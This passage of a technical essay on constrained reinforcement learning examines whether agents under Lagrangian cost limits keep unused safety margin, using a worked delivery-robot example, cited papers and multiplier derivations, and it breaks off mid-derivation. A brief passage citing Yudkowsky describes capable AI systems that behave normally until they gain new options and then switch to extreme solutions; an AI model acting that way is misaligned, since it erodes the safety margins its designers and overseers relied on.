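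Ray and colleagues don't apply saturation to their own scoring. When two agents meet the limit and earn the same return, the one with the lower average cost over training ranks higher, because fewer unsafe things happened. This score measures harm during training, not the behaviour of the finished agent, so it doesn't strictly contradict the saturation argument. But preferring fewer unsafe events would also make sense for a finished robot.

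### Limits and fixed penalties

The older way to discourage collisions is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each one. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a post announcing the same work, compares this with using a constraint, through the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and trips pay well enough, reckless driving can be profitable. With a constraint, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

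Ray and colleagues have two objections to fixed penalties. The first is that nobody can tell before training which penalty will produce a desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent behaves unsafely, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. The second is that even a penalty that produces a safe final policy does nothing to keep the agent safe while it is learning.

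The delivery robot is an example of the first problem, because no penalty reliably produces 0.20 expected collisions. When the penalty is exactly 10, routes A and B are equally good. Below 10 the robot always takes A, and above 10 it takes B or C.

A fixed penalty also favors reducing collisions further, however few are expected already. With a penalty of 40, the robot takes route C and earns 5. If someone added a route with no collisions and a reward of 4.7, the robot would switch to it, giving up 0.3 of reward to avoid the last 0.01 expected collisions, even if its owner would accept 0.40. With a limit of 0.40 instead of the penalty, the multiplier would be zero and the robot would earn 10 on route A. On the saturation view, the entire difference of more than 5 is wasted reward.

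Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) measured a loss of this kind in *Position*, though for a requirement unrelated to safety. They trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70 per cent, and tried 20 penalty coefficients spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50 and 54 per cent, and the other six pushed it to 75 per cent or more. They then used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a Lagrange multiplier, and 15 of them reached the target. Accuracy at the target was 84 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for the penalty that came closest, so overshooting the requirement lowered accuracy by about ten points. They acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a suitable penalty.

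Ramirez and colleagues also argue that limits make designers more accountable. Raising a limit visibly relaxes the requirement. Lowering a penalty coefficient relaxes it too, but can pass for routine tuning. They restrict their case to non-negotiable requirements, though, and accept that a penalty may better suit a soft preference or a quantity with no clear threshold. Someone who wants as few collisions as possible arguably has both a non-negotiable maximum and a preference for fewer collisions below it.

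Saturation is easiest to accept when the cost is a resource that someone has already set aside. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, trained language-model agents to finish tasks within a budget of tokens, tool calls or steps. Some of their reward schemes charged for resources from the first action, and others charged only for overspending. They scored each scheme by how far its rate of success within budget fell short of the best scheme's, averaged over budgets:

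| Reward scheme | When it penalises spending | Average shortfall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pays only for success within budget | Past the budget | 3.33 |
| Linear charge | From the first action | 3.75 |
| Sigmoid-shaped penalty | Past the budget | 3.82 |
| Sigmoid-shaped penalty | Before and after the budget | 4.31 |
| Linear penalty | Past the budget | 14.01 |

Rewarding agents for leaving some of the budget unused evidently didn't help them succeed within it. But the first four schemes differ only slightly, and each setting used a single random seed. The last row shows that starting the penalty at the limit isn't enough if the penalty is too mild at first.

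### An algorithm that spends the margin

Ray and colleagues would give an agent no credit for staying further below the limit than required. Fan and colleagues go further and treat that margin as unspent budget. They prove that when a constraint is binding, every optimal policy's cost equals the limit, so their Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient moves the policy's cost towards the limit whether it is above or below.

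Let $g_r$ and $g_c$ be the gradients of expected reward and expected cost, which are the directions in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises each of them fastest. Let $\delta=J_C(\pi)-d$, which is the margin with its sign reversed. Each update moves the parameters in the direction

$$\underbrace{g_r-\frac{\langle g_r,g_c\rangle}{\|g_c\|^2}\,g_c}_{\text{raises reward at constant cost}}\;-\;\underbrace{\eta\,\delta\,\frac{g_c}{\|g_c\|+\varepsilon}}_{\text{moves cost to the limit}}$$

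where η > 0 sets the strength of the second component and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The first component is the reward gradient with its cost-raising part removed, so a small step along it leaves the cost unchanged and cannot lower the reward. The second has a sign. Below the limit δ is negative, so this component raises the cost, and above the limit it lowers it.

Collecting the terms in $g_c$ gives $g_r-\lambda_t g_c$, which is an ordinary step on the Lagrangian with the implied multiplier

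$$\lambda_t=\frac{\langle g_r,g_c\rangle}{\|g_c\|^2}+\frac{\eta\,\delta}{\|g_c\|+\varepsilon}.$$

The first term is the local rate at which reward increases with cost. The second term lowers λ when there is margin and raises it when there is a violation. The algorithm computes λ afresh at every step instead of learning it over time.

For example, suppose the delivery robot chooses only between routes A and B, and training adjusts the probability *p* of taking A. The expected reward is 8 + 2*p* and the expected collisions are 0.10 + 0.20*p*, so the gradients are 2 and 0.20. The first term of the multiplier is 2 × 0.20/0.20² = 10, the slope of the frontier between B and A. Take η = 1, ignore ε, and set the limit at 0.20. On route B, δ is −0.10 and the second term is −0.5, so λ is 9.5 and the update is 2 − 9.5 × 0.20 = 0.1, which makes route A more likely. On route A, λ is 10.5 and the update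 is −0.1. With a fair coin, λ is exactly 10 and the robot stops adjusting. (With only one parameter, every change in reward also changes the cost, so the first component of the update is zero throughout.)

Spending margin raises reward only if $\langle g_r,g_c\rangle>0$, meaning that the direction that raises cost also raises reward. Fan and colleagues show that using a fraction β of the margin then gains approximately

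$$\beta\,|\delta|\,\frac{\langle g_r,g_c\rangle}{\|g_c\|^2}.$$

If the robot uses half its margin of 0.10 on route B, its reward rises by 0.5 × 0.10 × 10 = 0.5, to 8.5, and its expected collisions rise to 0.15.

With exact gradients and suitable step sizes, δ converges to zero from either side, provided the cost gradient never vanishes. The version they run is built on proximal policy optimisation. It rescales both gradients, caps δ, and estimates δ from a learned cost predictor with a correction from recent episodes. Their convergence proof doesn't cover this version, and they describe the estimate as a heuristic.

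### When the multiplier reaches zero

The standard update lowers the multiplier λ while a robot stays within its safety limit. Fan and colleagues point out that once λ reaches zero, margins of 0.01 and 0.19 have the same effect on training. The policy then follows only the reward gradient, and if it gets stuck at a local optimum well inside the limit, the multiplier won't move it. The boundary-seeking update keeps pushing the policy toward the limit, and pushes harder when the margin is larger.

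This is a real difference, but the push doesn't depend on whether the extra risk increases reward. With the limit at 0.40, the quieter variant of route A earns the same 10 as the original, with 0.05 expected collisions instead of 0.30. Moving from the quieter route to the original leaves the reward unchanged and adds 0.25 expected collisions. On the quieter route δ is −0.35, so with η = 1 the implied multiplier is −0.35/0.25 = −1.4. The algorithm would in effect reward the robot 1.4 per expected collision and move it to the worse route. An ordinary multiplier would be zero and leave the robot on the quieter route.

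Fan and colleagues note that their multiplier can be negative away from an optimum, and their theorem covers only limits that bind. A designer who uses the algorithm therefore has to know beforehand that the limit binds, whereas training with an ordinary multiplier would show whether it does.

### One task, two baselines

Fan and colleagues tested the algorithm on SafetyPointGoal1, a navigation task in which a simple simulated robot must reach a series of goals while avoiding hazards. The cost limit probably binds there, since Ray and colleagues found that unconstrained agents earned high returns on tasks of this kind by acting unsafely. Fan and colleagues compared the algorithm with CRPO, which switches between raising reward and lowering cost depending on whether the policy meets the limit, and ESPO, which combines the gradients of reward and cost. The boundary-seeking agent earned the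 most reward and kept its cost near the limit, while both baselines settled well below the limit.

ESPO's cost is low even though the method spends little time purely on reducing it. In *Enhancing Efficiency of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Sample Manipulation* (2024), which introduced ESPO, 99.4 per cent of its steps went at least partly to raising reward inside the safe region, compared with 35.6 per cent for CRPO. If ESPO behaves similarly on this task, an agent can pursue reward almost all the time and still leave part of the cost limit unused, which supports the complaint about wasted margin.

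However, the experiment doesn't include a method with an ordinary learned multiplier, so it can't show that losing the signal at zero does any harm in practice. It also doesn't include a slack limit, where the upward push could go wrong. One of its three measures is the distance between cost and limit, which the algorithm reduces by design. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a single task doesn't establish a general ranking.

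Other researchers share Fan and colleagues' complaint about cautious agents. Ma, Ji and Gao (2024), in *Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization*, say that constrained methods tend to get stuck in solutions that are either too conservative or violate the constraints, and they adapt the cost budget during training to escape both. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, criticize a rival method for not turning all its available budget into return. Their method makes an action less likely only if its predicted future cost exceeds the remaining budget, so an action predicted to use a tenth of that budget gets no advantage over one predicted to use all of it.

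### What the view assumes

Using the whole margin makes sense only if the limit is right, the agent's measure of cost is accurate and average cost is what matters. Ray and colleagues call the limit a human-selected hyperparameter. They set it to 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode for every task, from a wheeled robot avoiding marked areas to a four-legged robot pushing a box. The point below which fewer unsafe steps bring no further benefit is very unlikely to be 25 in all of these tasks.

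Measurement errors matter more when an agent has no margin. If the delivery robot's sensor misses a fifth of its collisions, a policy held at a measured 0.20 is really at 0.25. On route B, a measured 0.08 would really be 0.10, still within the limit. Ray and colleagues discuss the related criticism that a badly designed cost function moves the problem of specifying safe behaviour somewhere else. They reply that designers can learn cost functions from human data, and that a rule such as not striking people should carry over across tasks. This may well produce better cost functions, but the remaining errors would still matter for a policy at the limit.

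### Lowering the limit

Anyone who wants more margin can lower *d*, and when the limit binds, this is largely the right answer. Lowering the robot's limit from 0.20 to 0.10 brings expected collisions down to 0.10 and reduces reward by 1 unit. It needn't involve much extra training. The method in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trains one policy that adapts to new cost limits without retraining, and the agents of Lamb and colleagues adjusted to budgets they hadn't seen in training. But the loss of reward can grow steeply as the limit falls. Lowering the robot's limit by a further 0.05 reduces reward by another 1.67 units, more than the entire loss from lowering it from 0.20 to 0.10.

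Lowering a slack limit may have no effect. A reduction from 0.40 to 0.35 still permits route A, and the robot changes its behaviour only once the limit drops below 0.30. The designer has to know roughly where that point is.

A limit also can't represent how much reward a designer would give up for fewer collisions. Suppose the designer would give up 15 units of reward per expected collision avoided. Route B is then worth choosing over A, because it loses only 10 units per collision avoided, but C is not, because it loses about 33.3. A fixed penalty of 15 leads the robot to B even if no one has measured the frontier, while a limit does so only if someone sets it at 0.10. If the quieter variant of route A later becomes available, the robot will take it on every trip under the penalty. Under the limit of 0.10, the robot could still take the original route A on one trip in five and earn the same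 reward.

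## The case that an agent paid nothing for margin is not cautious

On this view, a robot that has 0.30 collisions per delivery under a limit of 0.40 isn't careful, though its designer might conclude that it is. Margin absorbs some of the errors in limits and cost estimates, but an optimal agent gives up its margin whenever that earns more reward, so nobody should count on the margin being there when the estimates turn out to be wrong.

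No author seems to make the full argument, which combines results from several papers. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, come closest. They complain that most penalty methods act only after a violation, "offering no proactive incentive for the policy to remain within predefined safety limits". In their example, a robot must reach a rock across a pond. The shortest path is also the riskiest, because the robot doesn't know exactly how its surroundings behave, and the reward alone may not keep it off that path. Their main aim, though, is to stabilize training rather than to make the finished agent more cautious. They state a theorem under which their method still ends at an optimum of the original constrained problem, where unused margin earns no reward.

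*Edge instantiation* (Yudkowsky, 2016) reports a more general observation by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that maximising some aspects of a solution tends to push the unconstrained aspects to extreme values. Below the cost limit, the collision rate is one of these unconstrained aspects. It needn't go to an extreme, as route A shows under a limit of 0.40. But where more risk brings more reward, the rate rises to the limit, as in the theorem of Fan and colleagues.

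### The robot with wrong estimates

Under a limit of 0.20 collisions per delivery, the robot tosses a fair coin between routes A and B and expects exactly 0.20. If the true rates are 10% higher than the estimates, at 0.33 on A and 0.11 on B, the robot averages 0.22 collisions per delivery and violates the limit. Any underestimate on either route causes a violation unless an overestimate on the other offsets it.

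Under a limit of 0.40, the robot takes route A, with an estimated 0.30 collisions. The true rate can be up to a third higher than the estimate without exceeding the limit.

A positive multiplier doesn't necessarily make an agent safer. When the limit is 0.20, the multiplier is 10 and the robot has no protection against errors, whereas at 0.40 the multiplier is zero and the robot has a margin of 0.10. By complementary slackness, the multiplier can be positive only when there is no margin. Since the robot at 0.40 does have a margin, the complaint about it has to be that the margin depends on which routes happen to exist.

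Suppose a new route D opens, with a reward of 11 and 0.50 expected collisions. Route D alone exceeds the limit, but the robot can mix it with A:

| Routes available | Best policy at a limit of 0.40 | Reward | Margin | λ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | A | 10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Also D (reward 11, cost 0.50) | A and D equally often | 10.5 | 0 | 5 |
| Also D, but with reward 10.01 | A and D equally often | 10.005 | 0 | 0.05 |

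The robot gives up its whole margin to gain half a unit of reward. In the last row it does so to gain 0.005, because any gain is enough when the multiplier is zero. If the true rates are again a tenth higher than the estimates, the robot now causes 0.44 collisions per delivery. Without route D it would have caused 0.33 and stayed within the limit.

New options like D are common. A city may open a road, or a software update may let the robot cross a junction it previously had to avoid. Further training can also find a route the robot had missed. Yudkowsky describes the same problem in more capable AI systems, which may behave normally until they acquire new options or search more widely, and then switch to an extreme solution.

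### Where the errors come from

Some errors come from how the cost is defined. *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression* (2025) argues that standard methods often use cost functions that oversimplify real safety constraints and so overlook risks. For instance, a delivery robot whose cost function counts only collisions may ignore a cyclist who has to swerve to avoid it.

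Other errors arise in learning, and these tend to be underestimates. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that when the multiplier is positive, training moves the policy towards actions with low estimated costs, and some of those estimates are low only by mistake. Suppose the robot knows two versions of route B, both with a true rate of 0.10, and has learned estimates of 0.07 and 0.13. The errors average zero, but the robot picks the version with the estimate of 0.07, so it underestimates the rate for the route it takes. That estimate then becomes a training target for others, and the error can accumulate. The paper found severe underestimation and poor compliance in SAC-Lagrangian, a common algorithm that learns from stored experience and uses a multiplier.

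*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) also argues that underestimated costs cause frequent violations in multiplier methods that learn from stored experience. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) applies the same explanation to methods without a multiplier, and calls underestimation the primary cause of violations during training.

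There is good evidence that cost estimates are often too low, but the mechanism in the example produces this bias only when the multiplier is positive. When the multiplier is zero, the robot has no reason to pick the version of route B with the lower estimate, so this source of bias disappears. The model-error argument is therefore strongest for limits that bind, where the agent has no margin and also tends to choose actions whose costs it underestimates.

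Errors can also make an agent too careful. *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026) tested a planning program that steers around a disk-shaped obstacle inside a square workspace. When its estimates of the distance to danger were noisy, or came from a network trained on only half the workspace, the program avoided safe regions and stalled before reaching the goal. When the distances were exact but its model of motion had an 80 per cent error in speed, it reached the goal but violated constraints in three runs out of five. A margin in the plan does little to prevent violations if the executed path differs from the plan by more than that margin.

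Training can correct some wrong estimates, so not all of them lead to a lasting violation. If the robot keeps counting real collisions and finds 0.22 per delivery instead of 0.20, the multiplier rises and shifts the robot towards route B. This correction fails when the count is wrong, or when the robot trains in a simulator and stops training before it goes out on the street.

### Bad episodes behind a good average

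Even if every estimate were exact, a limit on the average could still allow very bad episodes. *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem "expectation myopia". Suppose route B's 0.10 expected collisions come from one bump in every ten deliveries. On another route, the robot has no collisions on 999 of every thousand trips and hits a hundred things on the other one. The average is again 0.10, so at equal reward the two routes score the same at every value of the multiplier.

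The multiplier update has the same blind spot, as Tetteh and Fleming point out, because two policies with equal averages change the multiplier equally.

A low average cost does limit the worst episodes somewhat. According to *BCPPO* (2026), constraints on expected cost can indirectly improve the tail of the cost distribution but don't specify how it should behave. For example, if the worst tenth of episodes cost *T* on average and no episode has a negative cost, the overall average is at least *T*/10. The worst tenth can therefore average up to ten times the mean, and only a mean below a tenth of the limit guarantees that their average stays within it.

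Some trained agents come close to this bound. On a task where a simulated robot pushes a box among hazards, with a cost limit of 25, Tetteh and Fleming found an agent whose cost averaged 20 overall and 204 in its worst tenth of episodes. Nearly all of its cost must have come from those episodes. A SAC-Lagrangian agent on the same task had a mean cost of 8, a margin of two-thirds of the limit, and still averaged 76 in its worst tenth. Both agents earned a return of about zero, so they are poor examples of optimal policies, but they show that the worst episodes can be far over the limit even when the mean cost is well below it.

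### The Sauté RL comparison

In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) proposed applying the cost limit to every episode instead of the average. Their method adds the remaining part of the limit to the state, so the agent can act differently when little is left, and replaces the normal reward with a heavy penalty once nothing is left. They compared it with several agents built on the same algorithm, trust region policy optimisation. One used an ordinary multiplier, one used the PID version of Stooke and colleagues, and one limited conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst episodes.

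The results below are from a simulated arm (Reacher) with a limit of 10 and a navigation task (Point Goal) with a limit of 20. Each cell gives the mean cost, then the costs that 90 per cent and 99 per cent of episodes don't exceed.

| Agent | Reacher, limit 10 | Point Goal, limit 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 18.15 / 19.14 / 19.36 | 16.18 / 52.00 / 55.08 |
| Lagrangian | 6.44 / 12.44 / 14.85 | 19.21 / 52.00 / 55.05 |
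| PID Lagrangian | 5.68 / 10.02 / 10.94 | 18.24 / 52.00 / 59.78 |
| CVaR | 7.81 / 13.90 / 17.41 | 0.93 / 0.00 / 33.02 |
| Sauté | 4.51 / 8.78 / 9.12 | 0.19 / 0.00 / 0.00 |

Point Goal is the more interesting task because Sootla and colleagues deliberately set its limit near the cost of an unconstrained agent. In these figures, the unconstrained agent's mean cost of 16.18 is already below the limit of 20, so a multiplier of zero is enough. The constraint shouldn't change anything then, and it didn't. The two Lagrangian agents had slightly higher mean costs than the unconstrained one, and all three had the same 90th percentile, 52. The Lagrangian agents' average margin was small, and at least one in ten of their episodes had a cost over two and a half times the limit.

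Sauté almost eliminated the high-cost episodes on this task and scored 2.77, compared with 2.96 for the Lagrangian agent. That difference is well within the spread between episodes. On Reacher, where the limit binds, the multiplier agents also had bad episodes despite low average costs. That result is weaker evidence about optimal policies because, as Sootla and colleagues report, none of the Lagrangian algorithms converged there. The figures for both tasks come from training data, not from separate tests of the finished agents.

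But a stricter kind of limit doesn't give an agent an incentive to leave margin. In a third task, balancing a double pendulum with a cost limit of 40, Sauté agents with moderate to large penalties averaged a cost of about 38, and 95 per cent of their episodes stayed below 40. They used almost the whole allowance nearly every time. When the researchers hid the remaining allowance from the agent, its cost fell much further below the limit and its performance got worse. It apparently left margin because it had no information about how much it had already used.

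More recent tests show that Sauté's success doesn't carry over to harder tasks. The 2022 navigation task used a fixed danger zone to avoid unsolvable layouts. Chemingui and colleagues used the usual PointGoal1 task, with its varying layout, and a cost limit of 25. Over the last fifth of training, only 56 per cent of Sauté's episodes met the limit, compared with 26 per cent for constrained policy optimisation, which limits the average cost. EVO, which models extreme costs directly, reached 99 per cent, but its compliant episodes had a return of only 3.7, compared with 14.3 for Sauté. Chemingui and colleagues' own method, SteinGate, also reached 99 per cent, with a return of 9.8. It compares recent episode costs with a safe reference distribution and ignores reward while the costs look too risky.

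Tetteh and Fleming had less success on PointGoal1. They tried four families of stricter constraint, including one modelled on Sauté. As the penalties grew stronger, return fell towards zero while the worst tenth of episodes still averaged above roughly 130, more than five times the limit. They didn't test SteinGate or EVO, so the two papers don't contradict each other. The papers also use different measures. The share of episodes within the limit doesn't show how far the others exceed it, and SteinGate is designed to treat every excess as equally bad.

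On tasks where simulated robots run under a speed limit, several of the methods that Tetteh and Fleming tested kept even the worst tenth of episodes within the limit while earning a high return. They suggest that this is possible when episodes can often be both safe and productive. However, the worst tenth stayed within the limit on all of their running tasks and none of their navigation tasks, so something else about navigation could explain the difference.

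### Rare severe harm and frequent mild harm

Total cost can also hide differences within an episode. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) object that expected cost treats infrequent severe events as equal to frequent mild ones. In their example, two paths through a forbidden area have similar total costs, but one has at most three unsafe steps in a row and the other has eight. They consider the longer run more harmful, and propose measuring the longest run of unsafe steps as a share of the episode.

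They applied the measure to training, not to finished agents. On their hardest test, two algorithms had the same share of unsafe steps over all of training, 0.11. That overall share did not reflect a difference in the last third of training, when the longest runs lasted about 0.20 of an episode for constrained policy optimisation and 0.50 for WCSAC, an algorithm designed to limit tail costs.

The new measure also misses some unsafe behaviour. A Lagrangian agent had the lowest late-training scores on three of the four tests because it took the shortest way through the forbidden area, yet its final policy had a cost of 9 per episode against a limit of 5. Eckel and colleagues recognise this and recommend reading the measure together with the cost curve. The number of consecutive steps is also only a rough proxy for severity, since one fast collision can do more damage than eight slow scrapes.

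### Whether the multiplier is at fault

A defender of constraints can reply that all these faults lie in the cost and the limit, since the multiplier only weights whatever the designer chose to count. If one crash is as bad as a hundred bumps, the designer should give it a hundred times the cost of a bump. If long incursions matter more, the cost should rise with their length.

This reply is largely right for tail costs. Chemingui and colleagues replace an episode's total cost *C* with a function *h*(*C*) that gives more weight to bad episodes, and limit the expected value of *h*(*C*). Squaring is a simple choice of *h*. The route with one bump in ten deliveries has an expected squared cost of 0.10, while the route with a hundred collisions in one delivery out of a thousand has 10,000/1,000 = 10. A limit of 1 would allow the first route and rule out the second.

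But the new problem is still a CMDP, provided the state records the cost so far. If the limit on the expected squared cost were 20, both routes would be well within it and the multiplier would again be zero. If both routes also earned the same reward, the robot would have no reason to prefer the one without the hundred-collision trips. A better cost function changes which policies count as safe, but when the limit on it is slack, the agent still has no incentive to be safer than required.

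The same reply works less well for model errors, because a designer can't correct an error without knowing about it. But a designer who knows its likely size can allow for it. If the true rates could be up to a quarter higher than the estimates, the robot has to stay at an estimated 0.16 to be sure of meeting a limit of 0.20, which lowers its reward by 0.4. The designer has to add this reserve, since the robot has no reason to create it in the constrained problem.

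### Too much caution

The other reply is that an agent that always seeks more margin may do no useful work. The delivery robot's safest policy, for example, is to stay in the depot, where it avoids collisions but earns no reward. Hazra and colleagues accept that in their own pond example, too strong an incentive for safety makes the robot take such a wide detour that it never reaches the rock. Sootla and colleagues also concede that requiring every episode to meet the limit can be too restrictive for some applications.

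How serious this is depends on the penalty for a collision. Route C earns 5 with 0.01 expected collisions, so the robot would prefer the depot only if the penalty were more than 500 units of reward per expected collision. With a penalty of 15, it takes route B and keeps working. The reply works against an agent that always wants more margin, however much reward it gives up, but not against a moderate penalty on collisions below the limit.

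Seeking the safest option carries a subtler danger, because an agent that picks the action with the most estimated margin can end up picking one whose margin is overestimated. Jang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *EigenSafe*, had a robot arm pour almonds into a pan without spilling. At each step a program proposed 50 actions and a learned score ranked them by safety. Higher-ranked actions generally led to safer and more successful pouring, but always taking the top-ranked action did worse than the trend, and taking the tenth gave the best results. Jang and colleagues attribute this to the top-ranked actions being unlike anything in the training data, which makes their scores unreliable. They ran only 20 trials per setting, but the explanation is plausible and resembles the underestimated version of route B.

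Yudkowsky gives a more extreme version, where an agent must put at least four buckets of water into a cauldron. The agent gets no reward for extra water, yet it may keep refilling the cauldron by ever more drastic means to raise its chance of success from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent. An agent that wants to be more certain of meeting a requirement isn't necessarily cautious about everything else.

These replies don't refute the example of route D, which neither assumes a badly chosen cost nor requires an agent that always seeks more safety. If the designer would really accept a rate of 0.40, the robot does nothing wrong by mixing A and D. But a designer who approved the robot because it had only 0.30 collisions per delivery was relying on a margin that the limit never required, and would need to test the robot again whenever its routes or rewards changed.

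## Whether a slow or noisy multiplier keeps a price on a slack constraint

Complementary slackness holds at the optimum, which training only approaches. A robot usually has many collisions early in training, and these push the multiplier up. If the multiplier then falls slowly, the robot is penalized for every collision during much of its training, including those that the limit allows. It could learn extra caution that goes unrewarded at the optimum. A designer who counted on that safety margin would then get it, but only because the multiplier was slow to fall.

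Several papers describe multipliers that adjust too late. *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization* (Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues, 2022) studies image classifiers that can use only a limited share of their parameters. It explains that violations accumulate in the multiplier and keep affecting training after the network meets the limit, which pushes the solution into the interior of the permitted set. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (2024) describes the same overshoot with the standard update. In safe reinforcement learning, *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a multiplier that lags behind rapid changes in the policy, so that training penalises cost too little and then far too much.

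All of these works treat the extra caution as a fault. Gallego-Posada and colleagues want training to choose between two permitted solutions by their training loss alone, since the aim is to satisfy the constraint, not to minimise the constrained quantity. When the constraint limits collisions, the extra caution might be welcome. Whether anyone can rely on it depends on how long the multiplier stays positive after the constraint becomes slack, and on what the policy does once the multiplier reaches zero.

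### How long a leftover price lasts

While a policy keeps a constant margin *m*, each update lowers the multiplier by η*m*, so a multiplier that starts at λ reaches zero after λ/(η*m*) updates. The robot figures below are calculated from this rule, not measured.

Suppose the limit is 0.40 and the step size η is 0.5. For its first 40 updates, the untrained robot has one collision per delivery, which exceeds the limit by 0.60 and adds 0.30 to the multiplier λ each time. By the time the robot learns the three routes, λ is 12. At that value it prefers route B, whose margin of 0.30 lowers λ by 0.15 per update. After 14 updates λ is 9.9 and the robot switches to route A. The margin on A is only 0.10, so λ falls by 0.05 per update and takes another 198 updates to reach zero.

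The multiplier therefore stays positive for 212 updates but changes the robot's route for only 14 of them. If training stopped during those 14 updates, the robot would take route B, with a margin of 0.30. It would take route A, as it does at the optimum, if training stopped any later.

The multiplier λ rises with each violation and falls when the policy is under its limit. The early violations add up to 40 × 0.60 = 24, so λ returns to zero only when the later margins also add up to 24, which they do here (14 × 0.30 + 198 × 0.10). λ usually takes longer to fall than to rise because a policy can exceed its limit by any amount, but costs can't be negative, so its margin can never be larger than the limit itself.

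A small multiplier has more effect on an agent that can adjust its behaviour gradually. Suppose the robot drives at a speed *x* between 0 and 1, receives a reward of 2*x* − *x*² and has 0.3*x* expected collisions, again under a limit of 0.40. At λ = 0 it drives at full speed, with 0.30 collisions. At λ = 2 it slows to 0.7, which lowers its collisions to 0.21 and its reward from 1 to 0.91. Any positive λ slows the robot somewhat, but it speeds up as λ falls, and with η = 0.5 it is back at full speed after 29 updates.

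Several methods clear accumulated violations from the multiplier sooner. Gallego-Posada and colleagues use a "dual restart", which resets the multiplier to zero as soon as the constraint is met. This would reduce the delivery robot's 212 updates to one. Violations accumulate rapidly when the limit is tight and the initial policy is unsafe. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) addresses this by replacing the sum of violations with a weighted average in which old violations gradually count for less. If each new measurement has a weight of 0.1, an average violation of 0.60 would drop below zero after 19 updates with a steady margin of 0.10.

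The sum also needs a floor. *SPPID* (2026) notes that a plain running sum would keep falling while there is margin, a problem control engineers call integrator windup. After 1,000 updates on route A, the robot's sum would be −50, and a later violation of 0.10 would go unpenalised for another 1,000 updates. The usual update avoids this by keeping the sum from falling below zero, so a long safe period does not delay the penalty for later collisions.

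### Starting values and step sizes in common software

A lagging multiplier can make an agent cautious only if it was high at some point. Ramirez and colleagues note that multipliers typically start at zero. SafePO is a widely used collection of safe reinforcement learning programs. Its documentation, *Lagrangian Methods*, gives a starting value of 0.001, a step size of 0.035 and a cost limit of 25, with one update per epoch (a round of data collection and policy training). If the agent starts just 0.03 below the cost limit, one plain gradient step reduces that multiplier to zero. Measurement errors aside, an agent that never exceeds its limit therefore never trains under a meaningful penalty.

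A designer could deliberately set the starting value of λ high. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, which documents a similar library, warns that a large initial multiplier or step size may lead to low reward, while smaller ones may lead to violations. It leaves users to find a compromise. OmniSafe's *Lagrange Multiplier* also offers an optional upper bound on λ, which is off by default. A bound would shorten the decay by limiting how high λ could rise.

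The choice of optimiser changes the decay time too. OmniSafe gives the update as a plain step proportional to the violation, but SafePO uses Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by the typical size of recent gradients. Suppose the agent's cost is 50 for 40 updates, twice the limit, and then drops to 20, a margin of 5. The following figures are again calculations, and they assume Adam's usual memory settings:

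| | Plain step | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| λ after 40 updates at a cost of 50 | 35 | 1.4 |
| Further rise after the cost drops to 20 | none | about 0.2, over 17 updates |
| Updates from the drop until λ reaches zero | 200 | roughly 160 |

With Adam, the multiplier λ is much lower throughout, because a violation of 25 raises it no faster than a steady violation of 1 would. λ also keeps rising for a while after the agent starts to comply, because Adam averages recent gradients and the earlier violations still dominate.

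SafePO's experiments run for ten million steps, which would give 500 updates if each update used 20,000 steps. Either multiplier in the table would then be back at zero about halfway through the run, leaving the policy plenty of time to adapt. With a plain step and a margin of only 1, however, the multiplier would need 1,000 updates to fall from 35 to zero, so it would still have more than half its value when the run ended.

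### Errors in the measured cost

So far we have assumed that each update uses the exact expected cost. In practice, it uses the average cost of a limited number of episodes, so a few unlucky episodes can raise λ even when the true cost is below the limit. Lucky episodes lower λ, but never below zero, so the errors don't cancel out and the average multiplier on a slack constraint stays above zero however long training lasts.

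This average can be bounded because the multiplier behaves like a queue. The measured cost corresponds to the number of customers arriving in each round, the limit *d* to the number the server can handle, and λ/η to the number waiting. According to *A Convex Optimization Approach to Discrete Optimal Control* (2017), earlier work had shown that suitably scaled queue lengths equal the multipliers that such an update produces. Even when the server has spare capacity, customers sometimes wait because arrivals are irregular. *Simple and explicit bounds for multi-server queues with $1/(1-\rho)$ scaling* (2017) credits the standard bound on the average wait to a 1962 paper by John Kingman.

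The proof by Varma, Jhunjhunwala and colleagues (2026), in *Transform Method for Stochastic Processing and Matching Networks*, carries over almost unchanged. Let $\hat c$ be the measured cost, with mean *d* − *m* and standard deviation σ, and write the update as

$$\lambda'=\lambda+\eta(\hat c-d)+u,$$

where *u* ≥ 0 is whatever it takes to keep λ′ from becoming negative. At least one of λ′ and *u* is always zero, so squaring gives

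$$\lambda'^2=\big(\lambda+\eta(\hat c-d)\big)^2-u^2.$$

In the long run λ′² and λ² have the same average. If the error in each measurement is independent of the current λ, taking averages leaves

$$2\eta m\,\mathbb{E}[\lambda]=\eta^2\sigma^2+\eta^2m^2-\mathbb{E}[u^2].$$

The average of *u* must be η*m*, since it has to offset the average fall, and so the average of *u*² is at least η²*m*². Hence

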